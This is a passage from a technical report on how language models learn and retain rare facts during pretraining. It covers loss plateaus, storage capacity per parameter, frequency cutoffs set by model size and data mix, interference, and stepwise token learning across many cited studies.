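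Repetition helps in two ways. If the important token appears B times in the same sequence, attention reaches it B times as strongly from the start, and the plateau is about B times shorter. If one particular token turns up as the important one in a share p of all sequences, the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, a token that appears in half of the sequences shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its length, while one that appears in a tenth of them shortens it by only about 17%. The model learns the repeated token's answer quickly, which teaches it where to attend, so it then learns the other tokens faster. Similarly, celebrities in the training data help a model learn facts about other people.

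In the long run, though, the model learns more slowly with the repeated token than without it, and in more realistic models repetition can lead to overfitting. The formulas hold only loosely for a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, where the plateau grew as T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29. Repetition across sequences still shortened the plateau, but the reduction no longer followed a power law.

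In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a small data set also speeds up learning on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The speed-up remained when they used the entire data set for every step, so it cannot come only from reduced noise between batches. They argue that chance imbalances in a small data set make the weights in some layers grow faster, and that this growth helps the other layers learn. A small data set with random labels gave a similar speed-up. Adjusting the starting size of each layer's weights or its learning rate removed much of the difference between small and large data sets, so developers may be able to shorten some plateaus without changing the data, though the study did not test recall of facts.

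### Plateaus in mixed text

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that plateaus also occur in natural text, whenever a model must form a new circuit before it can do a task. Researchers have not isolated such a plateau for facts in a large model, but several results put an upper bound on how long one could last.

Attention circuits form early in real pretraining. In the three models studied in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), all in the one-billion-parameter class and including Pythia and OLMo, two simple kinds of circuit formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. One attends to the previous token and the other continues repeated patterns. Neither recalls facts, although the recall circuit also depends on learning where to attend. Memorisation starts early too. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), by step 1,000,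 less than 1% of the way through training, Pythia's loss on passages it would end up memorising had diverged from its loss on other passages. A model can memorise exact passages like these without being able to answer questions about them.

Chang and colleagues provide evidence closer to facts. They found that the gain per exposure did not grow between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. If a missing circuit had still been limiting learning at the start of that range, later exposures should have produced larger gains. The plateau had therefore probably ended by 170 billion tokens for the common kinds of fact in their passages.

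Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested OLMo-7B on 160 well-known facts as it trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. The model first got 80% of the facts about places right, such as the capital of Canada, after about 105 billion tokens, and reached 80% on facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the director of *The Godfather*, after about 290 billion. They suggest that names take longer because there are more people than places, though the facts may also differ in how often text states them. The earliest saved copy of the model they tested had already trained on 20 billion tokens, so they could not have seen a plateau that ended sooner.

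They also traced which attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, contributed to each answer. The number of heads that contributed only to particular facts grew from 11 to 99 over training, and most of those that did so at 838 billion tokens no longer did at the end. Heads with a general role were much more stable. A large model seems to keep reorganising how it recalls individual facts, whereas the attention patterns in the small biography models settled down after the plateau.

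Zucchet and colleagues also infer that a model keeps nothing it reads before the plateau ends, and suggest using synthetic text for that part of training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into 100 billion tokens of web text and trained one-billion-parameter models on it. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not remember them. But copies saved during training show that the model can learn such text and then forget it when the repetitions stop. Forgetting is therefore enough to explain this result, and the model could already learn long before the first quarter ended.

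If the plateau lasts only 1% or 2% of pretraining, removing it would give each fact only 1% or 2% more useful exposures. The gains in the biography experiments were much larger because the plateau took up a large part of each run. Natural text may also shorten the plateau, because it repeats a small number of facts millions of times.

A model could still have later plateaus for unusual kinds of facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, celebrity biographies helped only when they resembled the other people's biographies, so practice with birthplaces may not help a model learn which judge heard a court case or where a botanist collected a plant. If each unusual kind of fact needs its own circuit, the model can build that circuit only from the few examples in the text, and many plateaus could overlap and end at different times. Some may be very short. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*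 (2025), a transformer that only has to repeat one token has no noticeable plateau in its loss. Researchers would have to track recall separately for each kind of fact to find these plateaus, because a rare kind contributes too little to the average loss for its plateau to show.

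## How model size decides which rare facts are kept

A model past its plateau can train on a fact many times and still fail to recall it. Its parameters can store only a limited amount of information, and grammar, style and common facts all use the same capacity. This limit helps explain why small models miss rare facts that larger models learn from the same text.

### How much a parameter holds

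Storage is usually measured in bits. A fact whose value is one of m equally likely possibilities carries log₂ m bits, so a birthplace from a list of 200 cities carries 7.6 bits and a birth date from a list of 67,200 days carries 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li, who ran the celebrity experiments, used this measure in a later study. They trained models only on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry 47.6 bits. They calculated how many of these bits a model had stored from its loss on the values alone, from none if it could only guess to all 47.6 if it was certain of every value. GPT-2 models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per person, and about 1 bit after 100.

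Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings and calculated how many bits each model's predictions saved in encoding the set. The saving rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best possible solution.

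Capacity per parameter also varies with the model and the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.79 bits per parameter in two-layer, single-head transformers that memorised random labels. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits for a two-layer transformer that stored random pairs of keys and values. The table uses each estimate to show how many of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, at 47.6 bits each, would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters.

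| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, model compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 4.9 billion | 103 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion | 529 million |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | 2.9 | 20 billion | 426 million |
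| Song and Ye | 0.79 | 5.5 billion | 115 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, the model would have room for about 1.5 billion facts, counting five per person. *AFCS* describes a program that extracted 312.7 million facts from Wikipedia. If each takes about 10 bits, they would fill 1.6 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

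The largest current models have hundreds of times as many parameters as that. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but the idle parameters still store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts, using 8.8% of their parameters at a time, had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. So there would be ample storage for known facts if models stored nothing else and every fact appeared a thousand times in their training data.

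Neither condition holds in pretraining, and the two interact. Song and Ye found that the number of passes a model needs to memorise a data set depends mainly on f, the share of its capacity that the data set would fill:

passes ≈ 12 · e^(11.1·f)

This gives about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. They measured it only up to f = 0.51 and only on random labels. But if facts behave similarly, the exposure threshold τ rises as a model fills up, and rare facts are the most likely to fall below it because they have the fewest exposures.

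### Why the store fills in order of frequency

Suppose a fact has frequency p and its value carries H bits. Storing it takes H bits of capacity and lowers the average loss per fact mention by p·H bits, so each bit of storage lowers the loss by p bits, regardless of H. The model with the lowest loss for its size therefore stores the facts above some frequency cutoff and omits the rest. In experiments, trained models come close to this arrangement, although training does not directly select for it.

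If each fact takes up about the same amount of a model's capacity, the number of facts the model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N. Under Zipf's law with exponent s, the cutoff frequency, below which facts are not kept, is then proportional to N^(−s), and the combined frequency of the facts left out is proportional to N^(−(s−1)). At s = 1.23, doubling the model's size doubles the number of facts it holds, divides the cutoff by 2.3 and reduces the combined frequency of the facts left out by 15%. Ten times as many parameters reduce it by 41%, and ten times as much data by 35%. These last two figures assume that the other resource is not the bottleneck.

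A model therefore has two frequency cutoffs, one set by its size and the other, τ/D, by its data. It recalls only facts above the higher cutoff. Making the model larger helps only with facts between its old and new cutoffs, since both sizes recall more common facts and neither recalls rarer ones. This may partly explain why Christoph and colleagues and Gottesman and colleagues disagreed about which facts a larger model recalls better.

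### Compression and the shape of the size curve

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same cutoff from data compression theory. A program can encode a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gives it probability p, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A compressed description of a text can consist of the model and the text encoded with the model's help. If the model may take up only a few bits, grammar is the best use of them, because it shortens the encoding of every sentence. With more bits, the model can also store common facts, and then rarer ones. With too many, it would memorise noise, such as which of several wordings a page happened to use.

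Pan and colleagues assume that a grammar of fixed size determines the wording of text, while a separate process supplies the facts. In that process, each new sentence either repeats an earlier fact or states a new one, and a fact is more likely to be repeated the more often it has already appeared. This produces both Zipf's law and Heaps's law. The part of the best learner's loss above the floor that is due to grammar then shrinks at least about as fast as 1/D, and the part due to facts shrinks at least about as fast as D^(−(s−1)/s), which has the same exponent as Hutter's learning curve. The learner therefore picks up grammar first, and most of the later improvement comes from rare facts.

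For model size, they ask how best to divide C bits of capacity among the facts. If the model spends m_i bits on fact i, and d_i(m_i) is the loss that remains on it, the problem is to minimise

Σ p_i · d_i(m_i), subject to Σ m_i ≤ C

They assume that the remaining loss on a fact falls exponentially as the model spends more bits on it. In the best division, common facts get somewhat more bits than rare ones, so that every stored fact contributes about equally to the remaining loss, in proportion to C^(−s). A fact of rank k beyond the cutoff gets almost no bits and contributes in proportion to k^(−s). The total loss above the floor is therefore proportional to C^(−(s−1)), with the same exponent as in the simple calculation.

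Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Loss fell as a power law in model size, and fell faster when frequencies were more unequal. When they split the loss by frequency, they found that small models had improved only on the most common people, while larger models had improved on progressively rarer people. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data.

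When all people were equally common, loss instead stayed almost flat as models grew, dropped sharply at a critical size and flattened again. Pan and colleagues explain that no person stands out, so a small model learns nobody fully, and that beyond the critical size, models learn some attributes of nearly everyone. This can fit with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the number of stored bits grows in proportion to model size, because a steady gain also looks like a cliff when size is on a logarithmic axis. A model with a tenth of the capacity needed to store everything removes only 10% of the loss, while the last doubling removes half of it. Beyond that size the curve is flat because there is nothing left to store.

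They also compared the slopes of loss curves on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with those on artificial data with known exponents. From this they inferred that s for the facts in FineWeb-Edu is between 1.35 and 1.5, higher than the 1.23 that Smith and colleagues measured for scholarly concepts. They assumed that fact frequencies cause the slope, but other mechanisms can produce similar curves.

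### Mixing facts into web text

Pan's and Allen-Zhu's main experiments used text that was mostly biographies, whereas in real pretraining facts compete with other web text for the model's capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into FineWeb-Edu. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, kept all the people equally common, and varied the mixing ratio r, the biographies' share of the training text.

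With 320,000 people, 32 billion training tokens and a fixed mixing ratio r between 0.1 and 0.4, recall stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when r was smaller. Recall also had a threshold in r when model size was fixed. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing at r up to 0.25 and improved steadily only above 0.3. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million people, recalled almost nothing at r up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4.

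A model with 70 million parameters could easily have stored the biographies alone. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 140 million bits. The biographies of 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits if each person takes about 47 bits, as in the data that Gu and colleagues modeled theirs on.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing what the next bit of storage is worth in each kind of text. Let p be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. A bit spent on the biographies lowers the average loss by r·p. A bit spent on web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already stored the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text above its floor falls as N^(−α), the value of the next bit falls as N^(−(α+1)). In a small model, web text is always the better use, so the biographies get no room. At some size the two values become equal.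 Beyond it, nearly all additional room goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all, since every fact in them is equally common and becomes worth storing at the same moment. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is therefore

cutoff frequency ∝ N^(−(α+1))

If the loss on web text came entirely from Zipf-distributed facts, α would equal s − 1, and the cutoff would fall as N^(−s), as it does in a model that stores only facts.

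An experiment tested the formula on biographies of 10,000 people, divided into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. The biographies made up 1% of the training text. The cutoff for each model size was the frequency at which recall first dropped below 80%. It fell with model size as a power law with exponent 1.152, compared with the 1.283 that the formula predicts from the loss on FineWeb-Edu (α = 0.283). A model ten times larger had a cutoff about 14 times lower, while the formula predicts 19 times. The Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families had a similar cutoff in the popularity of question subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. That cutoff also generally fell as a power law in model size, at a different rate in each family.

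At r = 0.2, recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, on 512 billion tokens, and a 410-million-parameter model four times longer. The token counts imply that each person appeared about 3,200 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's, though the study's text swaps these figures.

If a fact needed only a fixed number of exposures, halving the ratio r would double the training time. The 70-million-parameter models followed this pattern when r was above 0.4, but at lower ratios the time rose much faster. At r = 0.25, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicted, and more than twice what a fitted exponential predicted.

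Removing some of the biographies raised recall. When Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the 1.28 million people, and so repeated each one four times as often, the 410-million-parameter model's recall across all 1.28 million rose from near zero to 23.5%, close to the maximum possible 25%. Keeping 56% of the people raised recall to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% put each person's frequency below the cutoff, and recall was again near zero.

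Stating facts more compactly had a similar effect. For real biographies from Wikipedia, Gu and colleagues added short records of name, birth date and occupation without enlarging the biographies' share of the text. Records equal to 30% of the original biographies' tokens increased the number of facts learned 20-fold.

Developers often test data mixtures on small models first. These results suggest that such tests can be misleading, since a source that does not help a small model may be worth including for a large one.

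### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Gu and colleagues assume that the trained model makes the best use of its capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examine how training gets there step by step. They began with a simple network that learned 32 tasks at once, with task frequencies that followed Zipf's law. In each task, the network had to reproduce several features of its input, some stronger than others. All the tasks shared one internal layer, whose width limited how many features the network could keep.

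Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = task frequency × feature strength

A weak feature of a common task can therefore displace the strongest feature of a rare one. Suppose s = 1 and the j-th feature of each task has strength 1/j². If the strongest feature of the most common task has a utility of 1, that task's fifth feature has a utility of 1/25, and the rarest task's strongest feature has a utility of 1/32. Forty-three features have a higher utility than that, so the network needs a width of about 45 before it learns anything about the rarest task.

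Trained networks matched this prediction closely for values of s from 0.5 to 2. When Huang and colleagues also gave the rarer tasks more features to learn, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. The length or complexity of a fact's value may matter in the same way, although only frequency mattered in the simpler storage calculation.

In their theory, a task changes the shared layer only to the extent that the network still makes errors on that task, and this affects whether a rare feature survives between exposures. In a wide network, the common tasks soon have nearly all the features they need, so their updates become weak and barely change the rest of the layer. In a narrow network, the common tasks still have unlearned features, and their updates keep pushing the rare feature out unless its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature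 in the layer.

The smallest example has one neuron and two tasks. Let θ measure how far the neuron has turned from the common task towards the rare one. After G updates on the common task with learning rate η, a small θ has shrunk to

θ_G ≈ e^(−2ηG) · θ₀

With η = 0.01 and 100 common updates between two examples of the rare task, about 14% of the gain from the first example remains. The gain decays exponentially with the gap, whereas Chang and colleagues saw a slower, logarithmic decay in real language models. In a network with a second neuron, each neuron specialises in one task, and the network retains the rare one.

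Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare-task examples fixed and changed only their spacing, to separate this effect from a shortage of exposures. They withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks picked up the task after each such batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of the gain and added to it. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

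Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiments with OLMo language models. They call the sizes 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though the parameter counts range from 7 million to 4.7 billion. Each model trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of one artificial task. They picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model had to predict whether the first of two tokens had the smaller number. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose number was the sum of the other two tokens' numbers, modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

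Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks, and they answered more of the unseen pairs correctly. When the comparison task came up 10 to 100 times per batch, models of every size reached about the same task loss for a given loss on general text, so size only made learning more efficient. At one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off one after another, each at a different value, while the larger models continued to improve. Supplying 100 examples every 100 batches left a higher loss than supplying one in every batch.

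Huang and colleagues also examined the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the task. A value of 0 means the updates have no effect on the task. In the 1B model, the average was close to 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20M model, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text often happened to change these neurons in ways that helped or hurt the task.

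These tasks differ from facts in the sense used in this report, because a model that has learned the hidden numbers can work out the answer for an unseen pair. The hidden numbers, which cannot be learned from any other text, are the closest equivalent to facts. A task also has many different examples, and learning from each one helps with the others. A single birthplace has no such related examples, so the problem may be worse for facts.

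### Losses that more data cannot repair

Huang and colleagues conclude that small models miss part of what larger ones learn even with unlimited data. They start from a common form of the scaling law:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks only the last term, since the middle term depends only on model size. Huang and colleagues take α to be about 0.46, higher than the 0.34 that DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study fitted. However much data it is trained on, a model a tenth the size has a middle term 2.9 times as large if α is 0.46, and 2.2 times as large if it is 0.34. Once the larger model's total loss falls below the sum of the small model's first two terms, no amount of additional data will let the small model match it.

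This argument assumes that the formula holds for far more data than was used to fit it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and they call the argument phenomenological, meaning that it describes a pattern without deriving it. Their theory of utilities does not need the formula, but the theory describes a simplified network.

The conclusion also assumes that the mix of training text, the model design and the training method stay fixed. Gu and colleagues improved recall without changing model size by training on fewer people, each repeated more often. Huang and colleagues note that post-training can teach small models tasks they failed to learn in pretraining, and they suggest that raising a task's frequency may take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

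Simple networks that missed rare tasks after 100,000 steps still missed them after a million. Gu and colleagues' longer runs and Pan and colleagues' repeated passes are consistent with this. Because all these runs were finite, they cannot prove that a model would never learn the missing facts. If memorisation slows down exponentially as capacity fills, as Song and Ye found, a run 16 times as long may be far too short, although the difference between learning very slowly and never learning hardly matters to a developer with a limited budget. Huang and colleagues did not test language models trained far beyond the usual length.

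### Telling three causes apart

A model can get a rare fact wrong because it was trained on the fact too few times, because it overwrote the fact despite having room for it, or because it had no room for it. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but changes in training affect each cause differently.

| Cause | Longer training on the same mix | Same number of exposures, closer together | Rehearsing old text while teaching the fact |
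|---|---|---|---|
| Too few exposures | Recall rises | Little change | Little change |
| Interference from other text | Little change | Recall rises | The model learns the fact and keeps the rest |
| No room | Little change | Little change | The model cannot do both |

Longer training tests whether a model fails to learn a fact because it has seen it too few times. In Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, 3,200 exposures per person made no difference, which rules out a simple shortage. Changing the spacing between exposures while keeping their number fixed, as Huang and colleagues did, tests for interference. This second test works only for networks of intermediate width, because a network that is too narrow doesn't learn the task at any spacing and a very wide one learns it at every spacing.

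Rehearsal can show whether a model forgets because new training overwrites old knowledge or because it lacks room for both. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and then on mathematics, with and without a penalty for changing its predictions on the old text. Without the penalty, the model learned the mathematics but got worse at the web text. With it, the model forgot very little, so it had room for both, and the forgetting had come from overwriting.

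When Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to a model with 6 million parameters that had already trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, every gain in Spanish made its English worse, even with the penalty. Changing the strength of the penalty only changed the balance between the two languages. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. In a related comparison, small or heavily trained models under a strong penalty never reached the target loss on the new text, even after 100 passes.

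These tests covered whole languages and subjects, in models that switched from one kind of text to another. Nobody has yet run all three tests on the same rare facts in a large model during ordinary pretraining, where the causes probably mix. Allen-Zhu and Li showed how the causes can mix in experiments with "junk" text, which carries no useful knowledge. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored 20 times less useful knowledge than one trained without junk. The gap fell to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000. But putting the same marker at the start of every useful passage also cut the gap from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, with the same model size and only 100 exposures.

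## How stepwise learning adds up to a smooth loss curve

A language model learns a single fact in stages, but its average loss falls smoothly. The best-known explanation is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which extends Hutter's argument about stored facts to everything a language model learns.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues start from three assumptions:

- Knowledge comes in discrete units, called quanta, and at any moment a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a skill such as continuing a numbered list.
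- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum follows Zipf's law, k^−s, with s above 1.

If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples, τ, the formulas for stored facts carry over, and the loss above the floor falls as

N^−(s−1) with model size, and D^−(s−1)/s with data.

The result depends little on the assumption that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on text that requires it. If missing a quantum instead raises the loss more the rarer the quantum is, in proportion to −ln p, the formula gains only a logarithmic factor.

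The assumption that every quantum needs the same number of examples matters more. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let that number rise with the quantum's rank k as k^δ. The data exponent then becomes (s−1)/(s+δ). With s = 1.23 and δ = 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes about 184 times as much data instead of 41 times. So a threshold τ that is higher for rarer facts makes the learning curve flatter, while a uniform one does not.

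Model size and data together limit the number of quanta learned, but the two formulas do not determine how the limits combine. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the quantization model to argue that more expressive architectures scale better, applies the limits one after the other. Its idealised learner skips every task with too few examples in the data, then learns the rest in order of frequency until it runs out of parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one smooth formula. Michaud and colleagues point out that larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data, which neither limit captures.

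### A test on 500 parity puzzles

To check that such a mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues used their 500 puzzles with s = 1.4, whose quanta they knew. Each puzzle had its own three secret positions in a string of 100 random bits, and the answer was whether those positions held an odd or even number of ones. Another 500 bits identified the puzzle. Parity suits this test because a network that has found only two of the three positions still guesses right only half the time.

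In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common puzzle came up about 6,900 times and the rarest about once. In networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, average loss approximately followed a power law in model size, amount of data and number of training steps.

The theory predicts an exponent of (s−1)/s = 0.29 over training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. The exponent was higher partly because the number of steps needed to learn a puzzle grew as p^−0.81, not as 1/p, so rare puzzles took less time than expected. This alone would raise the exponent to only about 0.35. The list also ended at 500 puzzles, and a finite list steepens the curve as the network approaches its end. For data, the number of puzzles learned grew about as D^(1/s), but only when Michaud and colleagues counted puzzles that the networks learned after average loss reached its lowest point, when training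 would normally have stopped.

### Estimating s from a real language model

Nobody has a list of quanta for real text, so Michaud and colleagues estimated s in two indirect ways. First, they measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Across the six smallest, loss fell as N^−0.083, which implies s = 1.083. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit this power law, and they left it out.

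They then tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, computed how the loss on each one would respond to small changes in the model's parameters, and grouped tokens with similar responses. Tokens in the same group presumably rely on the same mechanism in the model. One group, for example, consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest groups, group size fell with rank at a slope of 1.24.

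Michaud and colleagues consider s = 1.24 compatible with 1.08 because they estimate the grouping method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the difference matters a lot for rare facts, since halving the loss above the floor takes 36 times as much data at s = 1.24 and about 8,500 times as much at s = 1.083.

Both values may be too low. When Michaud and colleagues ran the grouping method on a parity network with a true s of 1.4, it returned about 1.1. The method also used only tokens that a 19-million-parameter model already predicted well, which excludes any quantum too rare for that model to have learned. For the other estimate, they fitted the average loss, but the theory describes only the loss above the floor, and ignoring a floor makes the exponent smaller. The Chinchilla study, which included a floor in its fit, found a size exponent of 0.34, equivalent to s = 1.34. Its models and data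 were different, so the comparison is rough.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the groups such methods find often do not match skills a person would recognise. It also objects that the theory treats quanta as independent, although many skills build on others.

### Tokens that depend on one unit or on many

Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it well depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. They use this distinction to explain why the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, while the loss on most tokens fell at several. But they had only one model of each size, so they could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were noise. They also concede that learning might be gradual, with no discrete units underneath.

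Minniti and colleagues show how several units produce a staircase in the loss of a small network. In one of their tasks, the answer is "no" only when two hidden bits are both 1. Each bit is itself a parity that the network must discover, and one of the two is shared with 31 other tasks. A network that can compute only the task's own bit can determine the answer when that bit is 0, which is half the time, and must guess otherwise. Its loss should therefore plateau at half a bit. The loss did stay there until the network learned the shared parity, and then it fell to zero.

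They also trained a network on 64 separate parity tasks of unequal frequency. The network generally learned the more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlation −0.80), and the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in the median task. When tasks built on one another, however, frequency did not determine the order. Minniti and colleagues describe a quantum's priority as its frequency divided by its difficulty given what the network has already learned. The network can therefore learn a rare task early if it has already learned the task's parts. A person's birthplace has no such parts apart from clues such as nationality, so it is close to monogenic.

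### Steps in the loss on single tokens

The most detailed evidence from real text comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. It tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set across more than 110 pretraining runs.

| What varied | Runs | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
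| Training steps | 1 main run and 2 repeats | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion tokens each |

The training text mixed Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code. For each token, they fitted an S-shaped curve

loss(x) ≈ A + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(x − x₀)))

where x is the quantity on the horizontal axis, such as training steps. The loss starts near A + Δ, falls by Δ around the point x₀, and settles at A. The larger λ is, the more abrupt the fall. Wang and colleagues call x₀ the token's learning time.

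In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token fell at similar times, so the timing depends mostly on the token and its context, not on chance. When the curves were lined up by learning time, the falls had nearly the same shape whether they came early or late in training. The tokens differed mainly in their learning time, x₀. Many were learned early and progressively fewer later, in a distribution close to a power law.

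If every token's loss falls in the same way, the slope of the average loss at x depends on how many tokens are falling around x:

−dL/dx ≈ ∫ p(x₀) · g(x − x₀) dx₀

Here p is the distribution of learning times and g is the slope of a typical fall. This formula closely reproduced the measured slope over training steps, data and model size. It also explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope for a 19-million-parameter model across four combinations of training text and tokenizer.

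Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the average loss is by definition the average of the token losses, and any curves that fit the tokens well will also reproduce that average when combined. The informative finding is that the drops in token loss are short and similar enough for one shape to fit them all. The fit also allows each token only one drop. A token whose loss improves in three small stages will appear as one wide S-curve, so the method cannot show how many tokens are polygenic.

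The order of learning broadly matches what we would expect from fact frequencies. On average, the model learns tokens later if they are rare in the training text or if it can predict them well only with a long context. It learns general web text, books and papers first, then mathematics and encyclopedic text, and code last. Token frequency can differ from fact frequency, though, because the answer to a rare fact may be a common word.

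Loss fell least abruptly on English knowledge text among the seven categories compared, with a median λ of 0.264 against 0.313 overall. The theory would suggest the opposite if such text consisted mainly of monogenic facts. But knowledge text also contains much ordinary prose, and even for a pure fact, partial gains from separate exposures would make the fall more gradual.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the distribution of difficulty shapes the loss curve by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line on ordinary axes instead of as a power law. The learning-time formula worked here too, so it describes smooth curves of any shape, and a power law appears only when the learning times are suitably spread.

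### Speeding up the average

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated the learning times of a billion tokens, and ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked passages and fewer of the low-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. A version that kept adjusting the mix throughout a run of 5 billion tokens reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast.

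The arithmetic experiments suggest why this works. Extra examples helped most when their learning times were close to the model's current point in training, a range that moved later as training went on. Adding these examples made the drops in loss happen earlier but did not make them larger. Examples far beyond the model's current stage did not help in the short run. When Wang and colleagues assigned random wrong answers to a set of such examples, equal to 5% of the training data, the loss curve hardly changed.

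Facts may behave differently from expressions. Short expressions teach a network rules that it needs for long ones, but learning one person's birthplace does not help it learn another's. Early exposures to a fact also produce gains that later exposures build on. A training mix that favours tokens the network is about to learn could improve the average loss while giving it fewer exposures to rare facts, and the resulting harm would barely affect that average.

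### When slowness comes from longer contexts

All of this is compatible with fact frequencies setting the slope of the loss curve, but there is a serious competing explanation. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) generated artificial languages from a tree of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with two symbols on the level below, and the bottom row is the text. They made the rule frequencies at one level follow Zipf's law, with various values of s.

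In the first experiment, networks were trained to name the top symbol from the text. When all rules were equally common, the error stayed high and then dropped in a single S-shaped curve. With Zipf-distributed rules, the error fell as a power law with exponent (s−1)/s, as in Hutter's theory, but only after many training examples. With 100 symbols, 100 rules for each and two levels, the power law needs far more than 10,000 examples to appear, and each added level multiplies that number by 100.

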